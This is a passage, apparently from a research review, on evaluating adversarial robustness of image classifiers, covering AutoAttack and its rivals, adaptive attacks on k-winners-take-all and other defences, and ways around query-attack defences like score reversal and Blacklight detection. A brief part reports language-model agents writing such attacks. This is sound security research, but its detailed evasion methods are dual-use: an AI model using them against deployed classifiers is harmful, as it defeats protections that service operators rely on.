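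AutoAE, described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022), chooses the attacks in an ensemble automatically. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per step. If one attack would break 30 more images in 50 steps and another would break 40 more in 100, AutoAE adds the first, because it breaks 0.6 images per step and the second breaks 0.4. It then recalculates the rates without the images already broken.

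Liu, Peng and Tang prove that the resulting ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and number of steps. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble. It doesn't cover attacks that were never among the candidates, so it doesn't limit how far the measured robust accuracy can be from the true one. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for each of two norms, with at most 1,000 steps, and ran both unchanged on 45 leading defences.

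*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that temporarily leaves the permitted range. This can help the search escape a point where all small permitted moves lower the loss. With a budget of 8/255, the search may first go as far as 12/255 for ten steps. It then returns to 8/255, apart from one step at 4/255 that pulls it back towards the original image. The next cycle of 30 steps allows only 10/255 at first, and the one after that 9/255. At every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true budget and checks whether the model misclassifies it, so every success it records is valid.

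Constraint relaxation reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 models. On average, it needed 38 times fewer forward runs and 16 times fewer gradient computations. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, AutoAttack needed 5,810 forward runs and 1,431 gradient computations per image, while constraint relaxation needed 108 and 65.

Relaxing the limit probably isn't the main reason the attack needs less computation. When Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation and kept all the other settings, the attack left 73.71% robust accuracy on that model, the same as AutoAttack, compared with 73.59% with the relaxation. Square Attack accounts for much of AutoAttack's computation here too. On another model, Square Attack alone took 3,873 forward passes per image and left 74.05% robust accuracy, while targeted DLR alone left 67.78%.

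The three newer methods are efficient on models with reliable gradients, but none of them includes a gradient-free attack. An evaluator who used only one of them would have no Square Attack result to compare against.

### How large the remaining gap is

The following CIFAR-10 models have results at 8/255 for both AutoAE and constraint relaxation. The first four rows identify models by their designers. The last model comes from geometry-aware training, a variant of adversarial training that gives some training images more weight than others.

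| Model | AutoAttack | AutoAE | Constraint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.58% | 66.53% | 66.51% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 65.88% | 65.83% | 65.74% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 62.83% | 62.82% | 62.66% |
| Wu, Xia and Wang | 60.04% | 60.00% | 59.98% |
| Geometry-aware training | 59.64% | 59.18% | 59.12% |

The gaps are similar in size across the wider tests. AutoAE lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 points on 19 of 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. Constraint relaxation lowered it by at most 0.26 points on 27 of the 30 CIFAR-10 models that Pan and colleagues list. The median reduction was about 0.1 points and the largest was 0.71, but AutoAttack did slightly better on one model.

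ImageNet results vary more. AutoAE reduced the figures for five older models by 0.18 to 1.44 points. On five newer and more robust models, constraint relaxation stayed within 0.1 points of AutoAttack in either direction.

Two of AutoAE's results are much lower than those of other attacks and need independent confirmation. The first is 64.40% on an ℓ2 model by Rice and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gives 67.68%. On the other 14 ℓ2 models, the two ensembles differ by at most 0.10 points. The second is 46.3% on Rebuffi and colleagues' model in the table, from an ensemble that Liu, Peng and Tang built specifically for it. Their general ensemble, drawn from the same pool of attacks, gave 66.53%, and constraint relaxation later gave 66.51%. If the 20-point drop is real, all the other attacks missed about 2,000 vulnerable images.

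AutoAttack gives very stable results across random seeds, but its small misses are partly systematic. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on four models, and the standard deviation was never above 0.018 points. Pan and colleagues took 18 images that constraint relaxation had broken and AutoAttack had not, and ran AutoAttack on them with 100 different seeds. It failed every time on ten of the images.

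These comparisons put the ensemble's known error at about a tenth of a percentage point for most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. They don't establish the true figure, and the newer attacks follow gradients much as Auto-PGD does, so they may miss some of the same adversarial examples. Still, different search strategies keep ending at nearly the same accuracy, as one would expect if few adversarial examples remained to be found.

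### Whether the figures can rank defences

Replacing AutoAttack with constraint relaxation would swap only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking of Pan and colleagues' 30 CIFAR-10 models, so the attack's error has little effect on that ranking. On ImageNet, a model by Wong, Rice and Kolter ranks ahead of a small model by Salman and colleagues under AutoAttack, by 26.24% to 25.32%. Under AutoAE, the Salman model is ahead, by 25.00% to 24.80%.

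The limited number of test images is a larger source of uncertainty. If the images are a random sample, the 95% interval for a robust accuracy p on n images is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is 3.1 points either way with 1,000 images, 1.4 with 5,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. For the current CIFAR-10 leader, at 75.28% on 10,000 images, it is about 0.8 points. When Pan and colleagues' 30 models are ranked, neighbours are on average only half a point apart, so many of the gaps are smaller than the margin of error.

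Liu, Peng and Tang ran AutoAE against five ImageNet models on both the usual 5,000 images and all 50,000. Each model's robust accuracy differed by 0.15 to 0.45 points between the two sets, and the last two models were still in reversed order on the full set.

Sampling error can make a model look more or less robust than it is, while a weak attack can only make it look more robust. Sampling error matters only for claims about images beyond the test set. When two models are tested on the same images, comparing them image by image gives a narrower interval for the difference. Suppose model A withstands the attack on 6,050 of 10,000 images and model B on 5,950. If 550 images are withstood only by A and 450 only by B, the interval for A's one-point lead is about 0.6 points either way. It would be about 1.4 points if the models had been tested on separate samples. The narrower interval requires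 image-by-image results, which a table of accuracies doesn't include.

The leaderboard can thus distinguish between models several points apart. A lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points is weak evidence that one training method is better than another, even if the attack's results are correct.

### Whether the test is realistic

Lorenz and colleagues object that RobustBench's budgets and small images do not represent realistic attacks. Someone attacking a real system does not have to stay within such a budget.

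Croce and colleagues defend the benchmark on the grounds that it measures a defined worst case. The perturbation budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so a robust classifier's prediction shouldn't change. They describe robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. The threat model can be realistic when an attacker submits a digital image directly, but physical-world attacks usually differ greatly from it.

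Croce and colleagues also compared models on three other image collections related to CIFAR-10, and those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on these too. This is some evidence that the ranking isn't specific to one test set, but all three collections also consist of small images. Their defence of the benchmark gives the robust accuracy figure a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that a higher-ranked model is safer in use, and they explicitly warn against that conclusion.

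### How papers in 2026 use AutoAttack

Papers that don't propose a defence now also use AutoAttack to support their claims. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which is about protecting training data, uses AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images to measure its models' robustness. It also varies the ℓ∞ budget, a useful check on the attack. With so few images, however, the 95% interval for an accuracy near 50% is again about 3.1 points either way.

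The paper presents AutoAttack as a response to Carlini and colleagues' checklist, but a fixed ensemble cannot supply the adaptive attacks on that list.

Bunzel runs no new attacks and measures robustness only by AutoAttack's figures. *VanillaBench* adds a comparison with ordinary models on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. An error of a tenth of a point in robust accuracy makes little difference to a comparison on that scale.

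## The k-winners-take-all defence and the case for adaptive attacks

One network in Croce and Hein's re-tests uses an activation function designed to disrupt gradients. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. An attack designed specifically for this defence reduced the robust accuracy of a similar network to nearly zero.

### Keeping only the largest values

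An activation function transforms a layer's outputs before the next layer receives them. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace it with a function that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values of y, and 0 otherwise

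The defence sets k to a fraction γ of the layer's size. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 outputs.

Suppose a small layer outputs 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and −1.0, and k is 2. The layer keeps 3.0 and 2.1 and sets the other two values to zero. A slight change to the image turns 2.1 into 2.04 and 2.0 into 2.05, so the third value is now kept and the second becomes zero. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 4 and the third by −4, their combined contribution drops from 8.4 to −8.2. With ReLU, both values would be kept before and after the change, and their contribution would drop only from 0.4 to −0.04.

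While the winners stay the same, the network is a linear function of its input and has an ordinary gradient, but that gradient contains no information about what happens after the winners next change. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer, almost any change to the input above a certain size switches at least one winner, and that this threshold shrinks as the layer gets wider. The proof assumes random weights, as at the start of training, and excludes changes that only rescale the input. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. Along a random direction, the margin between the top two classes stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

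Training also relies on gradients, but with respect to the weights. A small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few training images, and the loss is a sum over all the images, so the jumps mostly disappear. Xiao and colleagues trained these networks without difficulty.

### The original evaluation

The defence seemed to improve robustness at almost no cost. These are the worst results Xiao and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and γ = 0.1:

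| Network and training | ReLU | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121, adversarial training | 46.3% | 52.4% |

Xiao and colleagues, who proposed k-winners-take-all, knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences of this kind with BPDA, which replaces a component whose gradients are unusable with a smooth approximation. They argued that BPDA would fail against their defence because every layer would need an approximation and the errors would accumulate. They predicted that any other attack that estimates gradients would fail too.

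They also checked whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, a known sign of gradient masking. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, adversarial examples transferred from another network left 73.4% accuracy, compared with 50.7% under the best white-box attack. But transfer was the only black-box method they tried. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can seldom disprove a claimed accuracy under attack of 50% or less. The white-box attacks were also weak, using 20 to 40 steps and no repeated runs.

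### How far AutoAttack got

Croce and Hein tested a DenseNet-121 that Xiao and colleagues had released.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples, because its linear estimate of the distance to the boundary holds only up to the next jump. Auto-PGD did better, perhaps because its large early steps cross many jumps and some happen to land on an adversarial example.

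Square Attack compares scores before and after a change, so it detects jumps that the gradient misses. Its standard setting, a single run of 5,000 queries, stopped too early. When Croce and Hein gave it 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy left by the standard run.

### Averaging over 20,000 points

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255. They began with ordinary PGD and raised the number of steps from 40 to 400. The loss fluctuated heavily without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. After plotting the loss near some test images and seeing the plateaus, they concluded that an attack needed the trend over a wider region. Their final attack works as follows:

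1. Draw random noise for every colour value, with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the budget.
2. Evaluate the network at the image plus the noise and at the image minus the noise.
3. Repeat until there are 20,000 such points, and combine them into one estimate of the direction in which the loss rises.
4. Take a step in that direction, and start again from the new image. Do this 100 times.

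Accuracy fell to 0% on the normally trained network and to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues list the originally claimed accuracies as 13.1% and 50.0%, but the original paper gives the second as 50.7%.

Averaging helps because the jumps go up about as often as down, while the trend always points the same way. Suppose moving in a good direction raises the loss by 0.01 on average, but the jumps add random variation of about 0.1. A single comparison then gets the direction right only 54% of the time. Averaging 20,000 independent comparisons reduces the variation to about 0.0007, well below the 0.01 trend. Square Attack accepts or rejects each square after a single comparison. It can keep a square because of a lucky jump, and afterwards it rejects useful changes that undo that jump.

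The published description leaves some doubt about how the attack computes its estimate. The text proposes finite differences, comparing the loss at separate points, but the printed formula averages the gradients at those points. These calculations differ on a function with jumps. In the earlier staircase example, every gradient is zero, so their average is too, but comparing the loss at 0.32 and 0.52 shows that it rises. A k-winners-take-all network has slopes between its jumps, so averaging the gradients could still reveal a trend, but it would miss the jumps. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of black-box attacks on defences, describes the attack as an averaging technique for the gradient and says that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a query-based attack without testing one. Square Attack's 8.0% is good evidence that the suggestion was right.

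The automatic result of 18.50% and the adaptive result of 0.16% are also not directly comparable. They come from different networks, and the adaptive attack evaluates the network two million times per image, compared with 5,000 queries for Square Attack in AutoAttack and at most 100,000 in the longer run. The adaptive attack didn't require a new technique or a smooth substitute for the activation function, but someone had to look at the loss surface, recognise the problem and decide that so much averaging was worthwhile.

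The defence also made adversarial training worse. ResNet-18 with ReLU and adversarial training had kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in the original tests, but the version with k-winners-take-all kept almost none. Xiao and colleagues had generated their training examples with eight steps of PGD. If the activation function stops PGD from finding adversarial examples, the network has little to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combining adversarial training with another idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they attributed this to weak training attacks.

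### The other defences in the study

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. When several defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. Besides k-winners-take-all, the thirteen include the centre-loss, ensemble-diversity and ME-Net defences discussed earlier. The table lists the other nine.

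| Defence | Method | Original result | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose logits shift too much under noise | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Score how well each class explains the image; a detector checks the result | Accuracy above 0% even at 25/255 | Every attack succeeds on CIFAR-10 |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses and restores the image | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
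| Error-correcting codes | Each network predicts one bit of a code for the class | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| EMPIR | Three networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole | Attacks sometimes fail even without a limit | Every attack succeeds, with slightly larger changes than on an undefended system |
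| Mixup inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | About 57% accuracy | 43.9%, against 42.5% without the defence |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% and 55% accuracy, in two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that are unstable under noise or too hard to attack | PGD with cross-entropy succeeds on 8.5% at ε = 0.1 | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with no attack detected |

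Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and the twelve groups that replied confirmed the results.

The original paper on the error-correcting defence misread its own test results. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn any image grey. The paper took the steep fall in accuracy before that point as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that gradients were being masked and examined the code. Each network's output passed through a squashing function and then two logarithms before it reached the attack's loss, which made the calculation numerically unstable. When they attacked a version without these steps, using a margin loss, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when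 they targeted each wrong class five times and kept any adversarial example found along the way.

### Defences that AutoAttack cannot test

Five of the thirteen defences include a detector that can reject an input. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when the classifier mislabels the image, but against a detector the attacker must also avoid rejection. A sixth defence, the sparse Fourier transform, assumes a limit on how many pixels the attacker may change, and AutoAttack has no version for that limit. The temporal-dependency defence is a detector for speech recognition, so its inputs are audio rather than the images AutoAttack is built for.

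Running AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then passing its images to the detector wouldn't solve the problem. The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and measures how much the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score shrinks. PGD makes the model unusually confident in a wrong class, so noise can shrink the gap by an abnormal amount. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops near the decision boundary, where a little noise often changes the predicted class, so its images look abnormal to the detector too.

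Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave the attack a different goal. They picked an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image produce the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

Here z is the logits, x′ the attacked image and x_t the image from the other class. Since x_t is an ordinary image, its logits have a normal level of confidence. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Averaging the new goal over random noise during the attack reduced detection to zero. The original paper had also averaged over noise, but with the usual loss, which still produced images with abnormal confidence.

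A loss can also reward changes that don't help the attack. One version of asymmetrical adversarial training picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original adaptive attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others. This lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. They think a much lower figure is unlikely, because doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

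### Where the two kinds of test overlap

The adaptive study covers four defences that were also tested with AutoAttack. Both approaches cut the accuracy of the centre-loss and ensemble-diversity models to roughly zero. On k-winners-take-all, the adaptive attack lowered accuracy much further than AutoAttack did. On ME-Net with ordinary training, the adaptive attack left 15% accuracy and AutoAttack left 18.2%, but with adversarial training AutoAttack did better, leaving 26.3% compared with the adaptive attack's 32%.

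Tramèr and colleagues say that AutoAttack only partly succeeds on two of the four defences, and that their own attacks break both completely. The second of these can only be ME-Net, and "completely" is too strong, since their best attack left at least 13% accuracy on every version of ME-Net they tried. The two papers may not have tested the same networks, and Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images, so a gap of three points between their results on the ordinary version means little. An attack designed by experts also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it is still one particular attack.

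### Whether anyone can automate adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate every defence thoroughly. They observe that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They also propose, as an informal rule, that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

This would work against AutoAttack. The network with image-like gradients from the 2020 re-tests kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack, but only 0.53% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. If its designers rounded the logits very finely, every gradient would become zero and the three gradient-based attacks would fail. Square Attack would probably still leave about 71%, so AutoAttack would report that figure for a network with almost no robustness, though its software would also log a warning. An attacker who noticed the rounding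 could remove it and attack the network underneath.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the study, asked why query-based attacks would not be enough for all these defences. Randomised defences such as ME-Net are one reason. ME-Net resisted both a score-based and a decision-based attack in its designers' tests, but an attack that averaged gradients succeeded against it.

This is consistent with Croce and Hein, who recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Most of the models they evaluated use adversarial training, which changes how a network learns without adding any step to how it classifies an image. Such a model usually has nothing extra for an adaptive attack to exploit, so AutoAttack usually estimates its robustness well.

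The informal rule is convincing for any fixed attack, but it proves less than the conclusion needs. A program could examine the defence first and then put together an attack to suit it, as a human expert does. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program of this kind. They noticed that experts keep reusing the same parts, and sorted those parts into three groups:

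- Attack methods and their settings, from FGSM to Square Attack, with options such as restarts and averaging over randomness.
- Changes to the network, which the attack uses only to search. The program can remove a layer if its input and output have the same size, or use BPDA with one of three stand-ins: "output equals input", or a small network of one or two layers trained to imitate the component.
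- Loss functions, including losses that match the logits or internal features of an image from another class.

The program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. Using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy as the test, it tries BPDA at every possible place, then tries removing each layer that it can, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. Next it builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each for the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Testing every combination on every image would take too long, so it first tries many candidates on a small sample, using a statistical model to pick promising settings. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left. It always checks the resulting images on the original network, so an image that fools only the modified version does not count as a success.

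Yao and colleagues' program, Adaptive AutoAttack, produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. On the other 14 it was about as strong or slightly stronger. It is unrelated to Liu, Cheng and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack, which improves the choice of starting points.

These results show that a program can do much of the routine work in an adaptive attack. Its collection includes the logit-matching loss that defeated The Odds are Odd, and its option to remove a layer would handle the rounding example above. But it has these options because people had already invented them. Yao and colleagues say that they automate only part of the process, and that fully automatic methods still cannot produce truly new attacks. The search is also limited because the program first picks its substitute network using cross-entropy alone, so it could overlook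 a change that helps only with another loss.

A language-model agent can go beyond a fixed collection of attacks, since it can read a defence's code and write a new one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on published defences and on simplified ones written as exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the published defences. With a stronger model, the figures were 54% and 21%. Published research code was evidently much harder to attack than the clean exercises, and success on one was a poor guide to success on the other. Coding agents have improved considerably since these results from early 2025, so the low figures don't show that automation must fail.

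A 2025 study of defences for language models found the same problem as the work on images. Defences that seemed strong against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

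## Defences that mislead or confuse query attacks

Some defences target query attacks directly. They are meant for a company that runs a classifier online, keeps its internals secret and returns only its scores. An attacker who sees only scores has to compare one with another, so the company can try to disrupt the comparison by adding noise, altering the scores, or refusing queries that look alike. All three methods can stop Square Attack on a model that still has plenty of adversarial examples.

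### Adding noise

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model classifies it, so the same image gets a slightly different score each time. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the margin loss, and the noise can make it keep a bad change or reject a good one.

Suppose a change makes the attack worse by raising the true loss by 0.01, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The attack wrongly accepts the change about 44% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. Averaging 100 queries for each score reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.007 and the error rate to about 8%, but requires 100 times as many queries.

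A second problem is that the best score Square Attack has stored is often lower, by chance, than the image's true loss. Suppose the current image has a true loss of 0.70 and the attack has tried 100 changes that don't affect it. The lowest of those 100 scores is typically about 0.575, which becomes the score to beat. A change that truly lowers the loss to 0.65 then has only about a 7% chance of being accepted. Measuring the current image again before each comparison would raise the chance to 76% but double the number of queries.

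Qin and colleagues prove a limit on how often noise reverses a comparison:

P(wrong sign) ≤ 2Lν√d / |h|

Here ν is the size of the noise, d the number of input values, h the true difference between the two scores, and L the maximum rate at which the loss can change. The bound fits the intuition that small differences are the easiest to hide. But it is an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that noise misleads the attack at all. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this objection in *Dashed Line Defense* and point out that a defender needs a lower bound.

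In experiments with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images when the model added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging five queries per score reduced this to 16.2%, and averaging ten reduced it to 12.1%, even though the total number of queries stayed the same and averaging ten therefore left a tenth as many rounds. On ImageNet, averaging ten queries cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%, but NES, which estimates gradients from scores, did slightly worse with averaging there.

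Qin and colleagues then compared several defences on a larger CIFAR-10 network, tuning the attack and the amount of averaging for each.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Images on which Square Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.60% | 2% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60% | 11.6% |
| Further training on noisy images, noise of 0.05 | 92.40% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 49.9% |
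| Adversarial training, noise of 0.05 | 87.40% | 73.0% |

Noise alone did little against the tuned attack. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) had claimed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a small amount of noise neutralises most query attacks. Qin and colleagues think this overstates the effect, because attackers can take larger steps, whose effects are easier to distinguish from the noise. Larger noise works better, but the model needs extra training to tolerate it.

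Other defences add noise inside the network. In the same comparison, Square Attack failed on 24.3% of images for RSE, which adds noise to the input and to the output of each layer. It failed on 61.2% for PNI, which combines adversarial training with noise in the input or the weights. Both models were less accurate on unattacked images than the model with noise of 0.02.

### Reporting misleading scores

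Noise can change the model's answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), avoid this by altering the scores after the model has chosen a class. Their method divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the direction within each one. Ignoring a small adjustment for confidence, the simplest version, AAA-linear, reports a true margin m as

reported margin = 2τ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m

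where τ is the width of an interval and ⌊m/τ⌋ is m/τ rounded down. With the default width of 6, a margin of 5 appears as 1 and a margin of 4 appears as 2. An attack that makes real progress from 5 to 4 therefore sees the loss rise, and undoes the change. The reported margin stays positive, so the predicted class doesn't change. AAA also adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right, which can make the scores more useful to ordinary customers.

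Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
| AAA-linear | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

AAA-linear is obviously vulnerable to an attacker who accepts changes that raise the reported loss. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to 57.31%. They responded with AAA-sine, which replaces the sharp reversals with a wave, so the reported loss sometimes moves with the true loss and sometimes against it. AAA-sine kept at least 76% accuracy against both adaptive attacks they tried, but those attacks had only 100 queries per image, compared with 2,500 in the main test.

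Fu and colleagues gave a similar attack the full 2,500 queries. It starts by accepting decreases in the loss, then switches between increases and decreases each time progress stops. Suppose an image has a true margin of 8, which AAA-linear reports as 10. Accepting increases brings the true margin down towards 6 while the reported one climbs towards 12. Just below a true margin of 6, the reported margin drops to almost zero, and the attack takes that step when it next accepts decreases. Accepting increases again then brings the true margin from 6 down to 0, where the model's answer changes.

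The table shows the accuracy left on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network, a RegNet-Y, classified correctly. The budget was ε = 0.05. Simulated annealing is a search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Alternating directions | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Random noise of 0.02 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
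| AAA-linear | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

The last row is Fu and colleagues' own defence. It cuts each interval into narrow slices. As the true margin increases, the reported loss rises in one slice and falls in the next, so an attack cannot rely on either direction for long.

Its lowest accuracy, 66.3%, is well above AAA's, but it was measured under simulated annealing, which is a weak attack. On the same network with no defence, simulated annealing left 61.5% accuracy, while ordinary Square Attack left 3.1%. Most of the apparent robustness in that test could therefore come from the attack's weakness.

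The defence's formulas also suggest a stronger attack. With the settings in these tests, a reported margin between 0 and 1.8 always comes from a slice where the loss falls, and one between 1.8 and 6 from a slice where it rises. The higher intervals repeat this pattern. An attacker who knew the settings could therefore calculate the true margin. For example, a reported 1.2 means a true margin of (1.8 − 1.2)/0.3 = 2, and a reported 4 means (4 − 1.8)/0.7, or about 3.1. Square Attack could then run as if the defence weren't there. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. An outsider would need extra queries to work out the settings first.

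### Refusing similar queries

Square Attack submits hundreds or thousands of versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Blacklight*, looks for this pattern:

1. Round the pixel values, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the values, usually 20 at a time, and compute a hash of each window. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about its input. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 of them.
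3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with an earlier one.

Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, because an attacker can open new accounts. It clears its records periodically, for example once a day. Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks, with up to 100,000 queries each, and report that none succeeded when it rejected every query it flagged. It usually detected an attack within two to six queries.

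Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested Square Attack, which was not among the five, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Against Blacklight, the ordinary version failed on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but an adapted version succeeded on 93% of them, using 206 queries.

The adapted attack uses Blacklight's rejections to choose its queries. It first sends test queries to find how different two images must be for Blacklight to accept both. It then draws its changes from a suitable range, and draws again whenever Blacklight rejects one. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses. Feng and colleagues left the detector running throughout. Blacklight had withstood earlier attempts to evade detection by rotating, shifting or otherwise altering each query, partly because changes large enough to hide a query also made the query's score less useful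 to the attacker.

### What a failed query attack can support

These defences are mostly designed to make a deployed service resist an attacker who can only send queries. Robust accuracy normally refers to a different claim, that few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget.

With AAA, accuracy under a query attack can be far higher than true robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack with the defence and 0.09% without it. But AAA almost never changes the predicted class, so images that fool the undefended network also fool the defended one. The defended network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 0.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness and would undesirably raise the robust accuracy that AutoAttack measures.

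The same reasoning applies to Blacklight, which doesn't alter the classifier. If an attacker makes an adversarial example on another model and submits it once, Blacklight may have no similar query to match it to. Li and colleagues leave such transfer attacks to other defences. Random noise is less clear-cut because it changes the model's input and might remove a few adversarial examples close to the decision boundary. But Square Attack's higher failure rate doesn't show that the noise has removed any.

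The first claim can still be useful, because a company may care more about making attacks difficult than about whether an adversarial example exists somewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers of real services see only the outputs and would need many queries to find out which defence is running. However, the first claim needs a stated query limit and evidence against other attacks that use the same access. QueryNet, which trains copies of a model from its outputs, reduced AAA-linear's accuracy to 49.63% with 2,500 queries. Decision-based attacks ignore the scores, so altering the scores cannot stop them. Chen and colleagues consider these attacks too slow and transfer attacks impractical, but Zhang and colleagues misled commercial systems with transfer attacks.

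### When Square Attack does worse than PGD

Many researchers use Square Attack to check for gradient masking. If Square Attack does worse than PGD, they conclude that the model's gradients are sound. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) draw this conclusion about a classifier that separates malicious Windows programs from harmless ones.

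One defence runs the classifier ten times, each time switching off random parts of the network, and measures how much the answers vary. If they vary a lot, a second classifier examines features that are harder to manipulate. The defence also rounds the program's features, more coarsely when the answers vary more.

| Attack | Success rate against the defence | Limit per sample |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 35.2% | 20 steps |
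| Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack | 37.2% | Not stated |
| BPDA with averaging over the randomness | 31.5% | 50 queries |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 5,000 queries |
| HopSkipJump (decision-based) | 18.7% | 3,000 queries |

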